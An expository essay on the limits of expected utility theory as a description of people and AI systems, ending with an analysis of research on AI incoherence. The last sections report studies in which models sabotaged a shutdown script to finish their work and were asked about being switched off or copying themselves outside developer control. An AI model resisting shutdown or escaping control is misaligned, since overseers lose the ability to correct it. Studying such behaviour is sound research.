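*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) reports such a test on 1,182 Dutch adults. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided points between a blue account and a red one. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The number of red points a participant had to give up for each extra blue point changed from round to round.

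Suppose a participant can have up to 100 blue points, up to 50 red points, or any proportional mix of the two, and picks 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are 50 blue and 100 red, and the same person picks 40 blue and 20 red. In the first round they could have had 50 blue and 25 red, which is more of both colors than they took in the second. In the second they could have had 25 blue and 50 red, which is more of both than they took in the first. If each choice shows what they like best, they prefer each of their choices to the other. No utility function that always increases with more points can fit both choices.

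The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some well-behaved utility function fits all of a person's choices if and only if they contain no circles of this kind. Almost everyone is occasionally inconsistent, so Afriat later added an efficiency index that measures how bad the circles are. It is the largest fraction to which one can shrink all the budgets and find no circles when comparing the choices, so a perfectly consistent person scores 1. In the example, each choice would have cost 80% of the other round's budget, so the index is 0.8.

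The Dutch participants scored 0.881 on average. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. Of the real participants, 22.8% had no violations and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a common threshold for being close enough to consistent. An earlier group of students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though their 50 rounds gave them more chances to contradict themselves.

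Consistency varied slightly with education, income and age. The largest gap, between younger and older participants, was about five percentage points. Households where the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15% to 19% more wealth, after allowing for income and education. This suggests that the test measures something about how people manage money, though a correlation can't establish that consistency makes them richer.

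A high score gives only limited support to expected utility theory, because the test requires complete and transitive preferences but not independence. Someone who always makes the Allais choices could still score 1. Someone who put every point into the blue account regardless of the exchange rate could also score 1, though this would be foolish because both accounts had the same chance of counting. Choi and colleagues checked for this by adding a copy of each person's choices with the colours swapped and recomputing the score. The average fell to 0.733.

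### Coarse predictions

The model comes closest to describing choices between gambles when no outcome is certain or nearly impossible. Tversky and Kahneman note that people depart from it most at the ends of the probability scale. People also tend to avoid options that are plainly worse than another in every respect, but many choose the worse gamble when a complicated description hides that it is worse.

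Economists have mostly used the model for coarser predictions, about how large numbers of people respond to prices and incentives. One reply to *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post arguing that utility functions describe people badly, was that simple models of rational choice predict such responses well. Raising the price of a product reduces how much people buy, and capping its price below the market level causes shortages. Other readers disputed some of the examples, particularly the minimum wage, but few economists would dispute the basic prediction about prices.

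That success does not show that people maximise utility. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker pointed out that people who spent their money at random would also, on average, buy less of a good when its price rose, because they could no longer afford as much of it. A limited budget is enough to produce this result, so an economist could give up expected utility theory and still predict that a tax on petrol will reduce driving.

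## Limited computation and limited experience

The gambles in these experiments have two or three prizes each, so a person can work out their expected utility by hand. Most decisions outside the laboratory involve many more possibilities. The formula for expected utility has a term for every possible state of the world, and each yes-or-no fact the agent considers doubles the number of states. With 300 such facts there are 2^300 states, about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

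### Why exact maximisation is intractable

A problem can have a huge number of states and still be easy. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, describe an investor who watches ten securities for 30 periods and sees a good or bad signal about each one each period. There are 2^300 possible histories, but if the securities are independent, the investor only needs to keep ten running probabilities.

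Their second example allows no such shortcut. The agent has ten items and wants the most valuable set that weighs no more than 265.

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The obvious rule is to take items in order of value per unit of weight. This picks the first five, which are worth 322, and leaves 42 units of weight unused because the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best set, worth 375, consists of the items weighing 97, 52 and 116. The item weighing 116 ranks only eighth in value per unit of weight, and its weight and value alone don't show that it belongs in the best set.

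The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Trying every set takes 1,024 attempts with ten items and more than a trillion with 40. Computer scientists classify the problem as NP-hard, and nearly all of them believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If it is true, no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. An agent that always maximises expected utility would have to solve every knapsack problem it met, and those don't even involve uncertainty.

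People find these problems hard too. Murawski and Bossaerts gave participants knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items and a screen that added up the totals. Participants had five minutes for each problem, and hardly anyone used all of it. About 77% found the right answer when the obvious rule led to it, compared with about 7% on the hardest problems, where they had to pick four items correctly before the rule could select the rest.

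The completeness axiom is demanding for a similar reason, since it requires the agent to rank every possible option, including those it will never choose. Ten goods make 1,024 bundles and 523,776 pairs of bundles to compare, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 goods. (Bossaerts and colleagues give 102 million comparisons for ten goods, but that is the number of ways to rank ten things when ties are allowed.)

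### Acting as if

Economists often reply that people don't have to do the calculation themselves. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare people to birds, which fly well without knowing any aerodynamics. On this view expected utility theory is an as-if model. It describes people's choices as if they had done the calculation, so the difficulty of the calculation is a problem only for the theorist.

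But NP-hardness is a property of the relation between problems and answers, whatever method produces the answers. If an agent's choices always match the best option, the agent has solved the problem somehow. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) considers how "as if" explanations might avoid this problem. Appealing to unconscious or neural processing does not help, because the result applies to neural networks as well as to calculations with pencil and paper. Appealing to physics does not help either. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles quickly solve an NP-hard problem about finding the shortest network between points, but the claims did not hold up.

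Another possibility is that evolution or learning did the computation beforehand. This possibility matters most for AI, because training is an enormous computation that takes place before anyone uses the system. A trained network could in principle store its answers in advance, but it would need an entry for every problem it might meet, and van Rooij and colleagues point out that people keep meeting situations that neither they nor their ancestors have ever seen. Language models also meet new situations. When one gets a new knapsack problem, it has to find the answer with whatever computation it has available then.

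If the agent instead uses a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong, it does not maximise expected utility in those cases, and the rule is the better model of its behaviour.

Defenders of the expected utility model can reply that an agent could maximise approximately. The knapsack problem's NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst cases, and fast methods guarantee a set worth at least 99% of the best one. For some other problems, such as estimating a probability in a large web of related events, even a rough answer can be NP-hard to find. But an agent can also simplify its description of the world. An AI deciding whether to let its operators switch it off might consider only two acts and four outcomes, which takes a few multiplications. So the intractability argument defeats the claim that a capable AI will maximise expected utility exactly in everything it does, but it is only a weak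 objection to the claim that an AI will do so roughly in a few important decisions.

Coarse descriptions make an agent's choices less consistent, because the choices then depend on the wording, as people's do. An agent that classes every risk below 1% as "unlikely" will pay nothing to reduce a risk from 0.9% to 0.1%, but it might pay a good deal if the same reduction were described as a fall from 9 deaths in 1,000 to 1.

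### Resource rationality

In the 1950s Herbert Simon suggested that people satisfice, meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Computer scientists later asked how to make the best use of limited computation. AI researchers call an agent "boundedly optimal" if its expected utility is at least as high as that of any other agent with the same computational resources (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023, *(Ir)rationality in AI*).

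The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this into a research programme on people, which they call resource-rational analysis. Instead of asking which act is best, they ask which procedure for choosing acts is best once thinking has a price. In simplified form, the procedure *h* should maximise

E[U(result of *h*)] − E[cost of running *h*]

where the cost covers time and effort, and the agent can use only procedures that its brain or hardware can run.

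Tversky and Kahneman described an example of anchoring in a 1974 article. Participants watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Suppose people start at the number on the wheel and adjust towards the answer they would reach with unlimited time, say 30. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. Each step also costs as much as being wrong by two percentage points. After *n* steps from a starting gap of *d*, the total loss is

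*d* × 0.8^*n* + 2*n*.

Another step is worth taking only while a fifth of the gap is more than 2, so people should stop once the gap is below 10. For people who start at 65, the gap shrinks from 35 to 28, 22.4, 17.9, 14.3, 11.5 and then 9.2, so they stop after six steps and answer 39. People who start at 10 stop after four steps and answer 22. Both answers lean towards the irrelevant starting number, although each person stopped at the best moment. If thinking took a tenth of the effort, the answers would be 31 and 29.

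Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this prediction in 2018 with estimation tasks that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted their estimates less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher.

A theorist who can freely choose the penalty for thinking can make almost any mistake look resource-rational, just as one who can choose any utility function can fit any behaviour. The anchoring experiments avoid this by setting the penalties in advance. In *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) suggests using such models differently, to discover unknown limits that can show up as gaps between people's performance and a supposedly optimal model.

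Finding the best procedure is also a problem, and it may be harder than the original one. Resource-rational analysis mostly leaves this search to evolution and learning. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that this only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. The objection applies equally to AI training, which finds procedures that work well on the training tasks but doesn't guarantee that they are the best ones for the available hardware.

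### When a simple rule is better

Resource rationality treats a shortcut as a compromise. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that a simple rule suited to its environment can give better answers than an attempt to optimise, even when thinking takes no time or effort. He calls this ecological rationality.

One of Gigerenzer's favourite examples is dividing money equally among all the investments on offer. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 methods of calculating an optimal portfolio, and none of the methods was consistently better across seven sets of data. With 25 assets, an optimiser has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. It then puts the most money into the assets with the highest estimated returns, and those estimates are often too high by chance. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with 25 assets,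 the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares.

In other environments, a simple rule gives the same answer as the full calculation. Suppose four yes-or-no features add 8, 4, 2 and 1 to an option's value. Each number is larger than all the later ones combined, so the better of two options is the one that has the first feature on which they differ. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list this pattern as one of three conditions under which simple rules are accurate when the features' values are added together. Another is that one option is at least as good as the other on every feature.

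Neither example shows that ignoring information is good in itself. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved in 2018 that two of Gigerenzer's rules are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior beliefs. In their simulations, inference with moderately strong priors did better than either the rules or ordinary regression. An AI with the right priors could therefore do at least as well as someone using a rule of thumb, but more computing power alone would not give it those priors. Nor would a faster computer add to the historical data, which is what the portfolio example lacks.

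### Lotteries without risk

If people misjudge lotteries because valuing them is hard, a system that can value them easily should not make the same mistakes. But if their choices come from how they feel about risk, faster calculation wouldn't change those choices.

Dong and Mononen (2026), in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk*, study a theory in which people value a lottery at its expected utility minus a penalty for complexity. In one version, the penalty depends only on the number of different outcomes, which would be enough to explain the Allais choices. Suppose someone's utility equals the amount of money won. Before the penalty, option A is worth 2,409 and option B, the certain 2,400, is worth 2,400. But A has three possible outcomes and B has one, so the person prefers B if A's penalty exceeds B's by more than 9. C and D have two outcomes each, so their penalties are equal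 and the person chooses C, which is worth 825 before the penalty, over D, which is worth 816.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to measure the effect of complexity directly by removing the risk. Participants saw a set of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay out what was inside. In the "mirror" version, it would add up all the boxes and pay a hundredth of the total. The mirror in this example is worth exactly $22.50, so valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

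The 184 participants in the main experiment priced mirrors much as they priced lotteries. They paid too much when few boxes held $25 and too little when most did, and did the reverse when the boxes held losses. This fourfold pattern, which prospect theory explains by how people weight probabilities, was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the pattern strongly in one task tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Arithmetic did not seem to be the obstacle, because replacing the 100 boxes with four made little difference. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a mistake caused by complexity.

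*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* (2025), by Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu, attributes the results to confusing instructions instead. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among those who got every question right, the median price of a mirror was its correct value, while the median price of a lottery followed prospect theory. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of the participants gave answers such as pricing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

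Simonsohn also explains how confusion could produce the answers that prospect theory predicts. Someone who answers carelessly will often pick a price near the middle of the list, which is far above the average value of a 10% chance of $25 ($2.50) and far below that of a 90% chance ($22.50).

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to train participants, and that errors fell sharply as participants worked through them. Even among participants who made no errors, the average price of a mirror differed from its correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between the two tasks remained. About three quarters of all wrong prices were off in that direction.

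This reply does not fully answer Simonsohn's point. Careless answers pull averages towards the middle of the scale, and a person who is careless with lotteries is probably careless with mirrors too, which would produce the correlation. The direction of the errors isn't decisive either, because nine tenths of the scale lies above the correct price of a 10% chance, so careless answers would mostly be too high. Choices between two options are safer evidence, since random answers push the results towards an even split. Kahneman and Tversky's original problems had this form, and Wu used it and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors.

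Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce the pattern but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general features of perception, such as sensitivity to changes, and considered many of its consequences irrational. In a short reply to the blog post, Oprea denies having rejected prospect theory and presents the experiment as evidence about what the theory describes, so Oprea and Wakker disagree less than the titles suggest.

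Other evidence for an effect of complexity doesn't depend on mirrors. The economists Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt examined a million decisions in 11,000 choice problems and found that people chose much more noisily when lotteries were complex, which can look like a dislike of risk. Complexity probably exaggerates the fourfold pattern, particularly when people have to name prices, but the evidence that it produces most of the pattern is weak.

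### Learning only from one's own choices

An agent that stops choosing an option also stops learning about it. In 2001 the organisation theorists Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on one, hot or cold. An agent that overrates an option will keep choosing it and discover the mistake, but an agent that underrates an option may never find out.

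Suppose a safe option always pays $1 and a risky one pays $0 or $3 with equal probability, for an average of $1.50. A learner that values every dollar equally knows what the safe option pays and tries the risky one once. From then on, it takes whichever option has the higher average payoff so far, staying with the risky one if they are tied.

Half of all learners get $0 on the first try and never touch the risky option again. The others get $3, but three failures in a row would bring their average down to 75 cents, and they would give up too. To find the proportion *q* who ever give up, count how far the learner's winnings are ahead of $1 per try. Each try moves this lead down by 1 or up by 2, and the learner quits when it reaches −1. From zero, there is a probability of ½ of quitting at once and a probability of ½ of rising to 2, after which the lead has to fall by one dollar three separate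 times. So

*q* = ½ + ½*q*³

and the solution that applies here is *q* = 0.618. Nearly 62% of learners end up permanently with the worse option, without any taste for safety. If the risky option paid $0 or $2, so that the averages were equal, every learner would sooner or later settle on the safe one.

Yael Niv and colleagues found the same kind of caution in simulated bumblebees in 2002. They used artificial evolution to select learning rules that collected a lot of nectar. The resulting bees, whose utility was simply the amount of nectar, preferred flowers with a steady supply to flowers with a variable one, even when they had evolved in a world without risk.

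Limited experience can also make a learner reckless. If an option ends in disaster 1% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the disaster. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learned the odds by sampling chose as if they gave rare events too little weight, while people who read the odds chose as if they gave them too much.

A reinforcement learning system shows the hot stove effect if it learns only from its own actions and starts exploring less before its estimates are good. Occasional exploration is enough to correct a learner that averages over its whole history, but it helps much less if the learner gives most weight to recent results. In the example above, a learner that uses only the latest result and tries the less promising option one time in ten chooses the better option 18% of the time.

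Language models do not face this problem in pretraining, because their behaviour doesn't determine which text they see next. They can face it in reinforcement learning, where a strategy that fails the first few times becomes rarer and so gets fewer chances to succeed. Developers can reduce the effect by sampling many attempts at each problem. AI systems can also pool their experience in a way that people can't. If a thousand copies of the learner each tried the risky option once and shared the results, the average would be close to $1.50, and they would all keep choosing it.

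### A network trained on arithmetic

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, tested whether calculation could produce human-like patterns without any human text. They trained Arithmetic-GPT, a small language model with about 10 million parameters, on a million equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. In one version, numbers appeared in the equations as often as they do in everyday life, so about 60% of the probabilities were below 10% or above 90%.

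Zhu and colleagues gave the model the calculations needed to compare two gambles, took the numbers from its last internal layer, and used regression to find the combination of those numbers that best predicted how often people chose each gamble. The model itself never made any choices. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices this method and some alternatives explained in Peterson and colleagues' large collection of gambles.

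| Basis of the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT before any training | 21.0% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers, corrupted answers | 61.4% |
| LLaMA-3, a language model with 70 billion parameters | 66.2% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, evenly spread numbers | 69.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, everyday numbers | 70.8% |
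| Network trained directly on people's choices | 82.7% |

The comparison with prospect theory makes Arithmetic-GPT look better than it should. Prospect theory has a few adjustable numbers, while the regression could draw on 960 numbers for each problem, although Zhu and colleagues adjusted their results for this. The version with corrupted answers also beat prospect theory, so much of the success must come from fitting a rich description of the numbers to human data. Using everyday numbers instead of evenly spread ones improved the prediction by only 1.5 percentage points.

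When the model was trained on everyday numbers, its internal scale for probabilities was steep near 0 and 1 and flat in the middle. The best-fitting value of γ in the weighting function was 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains. The scale likely has this shape because a small network does best by telling apart the probabilities it sees most often. The models trained on other numbers had less human-like scales, and so did LLaMA-3.

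Arithmetic-GPT has no body and was not trained on anything written by people, so neither a body nor human text is necessary for this distortion. Limited capacity and training on an uneven distribution of numbers can be enough. A language model's resemblance to people is therefore weak evidence that it copied them. The result doesn't prove that people weight probabilities for the same reason.

### How far AI systems share these limits

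Every physical system has finite computing power and a finite history, so both of these causes apply to AI systems. But AI systems reach their limits on different tasks than people do. People have a reason to avoid complicated lotteries, because valuing them takes effort. A language model that can run a short program will calculate the exact value of a lottery with a hundred prizes, so that reason doesn't apply to it. When the same model plans a company's purchases, it faces knapsack problems with thousands of items, and it will take shortcuts that may look nothing like human ones. The shortcuts depend on its hardware, the time it has for each answer and the tasks in its training.

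Training on human text can give an AI human shortcuts it doesn't need. An AI trained on thousands of anchored estimates could learn to produce them, even if adjusting further from the anchor would take almost no extra computation.

Anchoring weakens when thinking takes less time or effort, and exploration and pooled experience counter the hot stove effect. Larger language models answer probability questions better than smaller ones, though longer reasoning can make a model's answers less consistent. None of this makes exact maximisation possible in general. For example, a computer that is a thousand times faster can try every set in a knapsack problem with only about ten more items than before in the same time.

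## Random variation in choice

People sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again, whereas a shortcut that gives a wrong answer will usually repeat it. In 1989 the economist Colin Camerer gave participants the same choice between gambles twice in one session, and 31.6% of them reversed their answer. John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) asked 80 people the same 100 questions about gambles on two different days, and about a quarter of the answers changed. Nobody had learned anything new about the gambles in between.

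If someone picks the option they like better with probability *p*, independently each time, their two answers to the same question differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). A reversal rate of 25% then implies that *p* is about 0.85, so they choose the option they like less about 15% of the time, not 25%. Someone who tossed a coin would reverse half the time.

### Utility with noise

A random utility model is a model in which the better option is chosen more often but not always, because each valuation contains noise. Every time the agent considers an option, it adds a random error to the option's fixed utility, then takes whichever option has the highest total. With the most common assumption about the errors, the probability of choosing A over B is

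P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)) / τ))

where τ measures the amount of noise. Two equally good options each have a 50% chance. If A is better by τ, the agent picks it 73% of the time, and if A is better by 3τ, 95% of the time. Mistakes are therefore common in close choices and rare when a lot is at stake.

Random variation alone can produce apparent violations of transitivity. Let τ be 1, and let A, B and C have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The agent picks A over B 62% of the time, B over C 62% of the time, and A over C 73% of the time. In one round of three choices, the chance of picking A over B, B over C and then C over A is 0.62 × 0.62 × 0.27, or about 10%. The opposite circle is equally likely, so an agent with transitive utilities will appear to have circular preferences in about 21% of rounds, not far below the 25% that coin tossing would give. If the steps between the options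 were 1.76, which gives a reversal rate of 25% for neighbouring options, circles would appear in about 4% of rounds.

Under this model, circular choices run in either direction equally often, whereas truly circular preferences would mostly run one way. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people's choices, including moral ones, fit transitive preferences once the model allows for noise.

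Adding noise to expected utility theory does not explain the Allais paradox, however. In both of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, the two options differ in expected utility by the same amount, and the logistic formula depends only on that difference. Each person should therefore choose D as often as B, however noisy their choices are, but most respondents chose B and few chose D.

### Risk aversion from imprecise numbers

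In the logistic model, noise makes choices erratic but does not bias them towards caution. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that the noise enters earlier, when people perceive the amounts of money, and that it produces both erratic choices and risk aversion.

Suppose someone can have $*C* for certain or a probability *p* of $*X*. They register each amount on a logarithmic scale, so that going from $10 to $20 feels like as big a step as going from $100 to $200. Each reading contains a random error with standard deviation ν. They also know from experience that amounts like these usually vary by σ on the same scale. An unusually high reading is probably too high, so the best estimate moves each reading back towards the average and keeps only a fraction

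β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

of the distance. This shrinks the apparent difference between *X* and *C*, which means that *X* must be larger before the gamble looks worthwhile. Garcia (2019), in *Predicting Risk Attitudes from the Precision of Mental Magnitude Representation*, gives the resulting probability of choosing the gamble, which is

P(gamble) = Φ( [log(*X*/*C*) − (1/β) × log(1/*p*)] / (√2 × ν) )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

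If σ is 0.4 and ν is 0.2, then β is 0.8. Offered $10 for certain or an even chance of a prize, this person takes the gamble 27% of the time when the prize is $20, half the time when it is $23.78, and 79% of the time when it is $30. They look risk-averse, even though they value every dollar equally and are trying to maximize their average winnings. Khaw and colleagues describe the bias as part of an optimal decision rule for someone who perceives the amounts imprecisely.

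The formula depends only on the ratio of the amounts, so this person is equally cautious about $10 and $10,000, and Rabin's absurd conclusions do not follow. The same shrinkage makes a large possible loss look smaller than it is, which favours gambling, as in the reflection effect. But the simplest version of the model does not explain why people refuse a coin toss that would lose them $100 or win them $110. It shrinks both amounts alike, so $110 still looks larger than $100 more often than not.

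Any system that perceives numbers imprecisely would benefit from shrinking its estimates in this way. A small network might benefit, since Arithmetic-GPT represented probabilities unevenly. An AI system that passes the amounts to a calculator would not need to shrink its estimates.

### Sampling in language models

Language models have a source of randomness that people lack. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that the standard sampling formula is exactly a random utility model, with the scores as utilities. When the only possible answers are "A" and "B", it reduces to the logistic formula above.

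Here τ is the temperature setting. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token. An economist has to infer a person's utilities from their choices, but a researcher with access to a model's internal numbers can read the scores directly and turn off the noise.

Turning off random sampling does not make a model fully consistent, because irrelevant details of the question can still change the scores it assigns to possible next tokens. Sampling has larger effects when a model reasons at length before answering. Each token becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so one unusual word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

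### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that fears about misaligned superintelligence rest on the untested assumption that a very intelligent system will also pursue a single goal very consistently. People are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet they are a "hot mess" of changing and conflicting aims. Sohl-Dickstein hypothesized that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

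To test it, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour. Among living creatures, organisations and machine learning models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent.

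This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein partly acknowledged. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted the coherence question in different ways. They may also have found intelligent entities harder to understand. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look less coherent, because we can explain more of what the anemone does.

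### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced the opinions with measurements. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, or the share of the model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

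The table shows three imaginary models answering a question four times. The right answer is 10.

| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Third | 10, 10, 10, 12 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Hägele and colleagues sum the variance across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly use a logarithm-based version of the split of error into bias and variance.

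They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general knowledge questions from MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

The most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning, or with the number of actions in the software tasks. Harder questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. But setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

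The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, bias and variance both fell, but bias fell faster, meaning that the networks improved at identifying the target more quickly than at reaching it reliably.

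Averaging several independent attempts reduces error-incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If the second model in the table averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with o4-mini in groups of up to 32 answers. They add that an AI acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't repeat an action such as sending an email and average the results.

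Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

### What the ratio leaves out

RobertM's post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the measure is relative. The third model in the table has an eighth of the second model's error but a higher error-incoherence. A superhuman system that rarely failed could score close to 1, and that would give people little reassurance. One of the researchers replied in the comments that it would still be somewhat reassuring, because any unintended goal would then differ between copies of the system and from one moment to the next. The researchers also agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion,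 and revised their blog post to clarify that they measured only the make-up of errors.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem with the results on model size. When each answer is a single letter, error-incoherence is approximately

(share of answers that differ from the model's most common answer) / (share of answers that are wrong).

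A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum, because its only errors are its deviations from its usual answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

If incoherence is measured as the share of a model's errors that are departures from its usual answer, a model can look less coherent as it improves. Suppose a small model answers ten questions many times. On five of them it gives the same wrong answer every time, and it gets the other five right 70% of the time. It departs from its usual answer in 15% of attempts and is wrong in 65%, so its incoherence score is 0.15 / 0.65 = 0.23. A larger model gives the same wrong answer every time on only one question and gets the other nine right 90% of the time. It departs from its usual answer in 9% of attempts and is wrong in 19%, so its score is higher, at 0.09 / 0.19 = 0.47.

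Squared error has the same problem. If a model answers a two-option question correctly with probability *p*, the bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). These sum to 1 − *p*, so error-incoherence equals *p*, the model's accuracy.

Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three families. Larger models were therefore more consistent in this data, and the claim that scale makes models less coherent on hard questions does not hold.

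The finding about length holds up better. Where short and long attempts at the same question are about equally accurate, a higher ratio means that the answers vary more. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves may explain this. If only one or two of the options can be defended with a short argument, short attempts will tend to agree, whoever is answering. A model might also reason for longer because it is already confused. Long attempts should still vary more in either case, but both possibilities make it doubtful that the extra reasoning causes the variation.

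### Answers and goals

An agent can vary its actions while pursuing a single goal, so even a perfect measure of variation in answers would not measure variation in goals. A good poker player bluffs at random because a predictable player loses, and a system looking for a way into a computer network might try something different each time. Nor does a consistent error have to come from a wrong goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has a large bias, but the cause is probably missing knowledge rather than a wrong goal.

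One reader of RobertM's post defended the view that scattered failures are some evidence against a system that is very good at achieving things and has the wrong goal. Such a system could identify which action served that goal and would usually take it, so its failures should be consistent. This seems right where the system has an opportunity to pursue the wrong goal, but science questions and software repairs offer few. Hägele and colleagues say that the training objective in their tasks did not differ meaningfully from the intended one, and that consistent errors could come to dominate where the two do differ.

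The safety questions are more relevant. When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, although Hägele and colleagues picked this example because it was among the most variable. Graham and colleagues suggest that a coherent agent might vary like this because it finds the question ambiguous or has no preference between the answers. For example, some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, but mostly stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. When other researchers added a neutral option to forced choices about whose lives to save, GPT-4o picked it every time.

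### A repeat on newer models

Hägele and colleagues tested models that were among the best available in the summer of 2025 but are now old. Graham and colleagues used a different method to test 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including the much newer Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They wrote 175 short questions that a coherent agent would have little reason to answer differently each time. One question was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another was what the model would do if it could copy itself to servers outside its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another model grouped the answers into incompatible positions.

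On average, the 16 models gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. The share of questions on which a model gave the same position all 20 times ranged from 71% to 94%.

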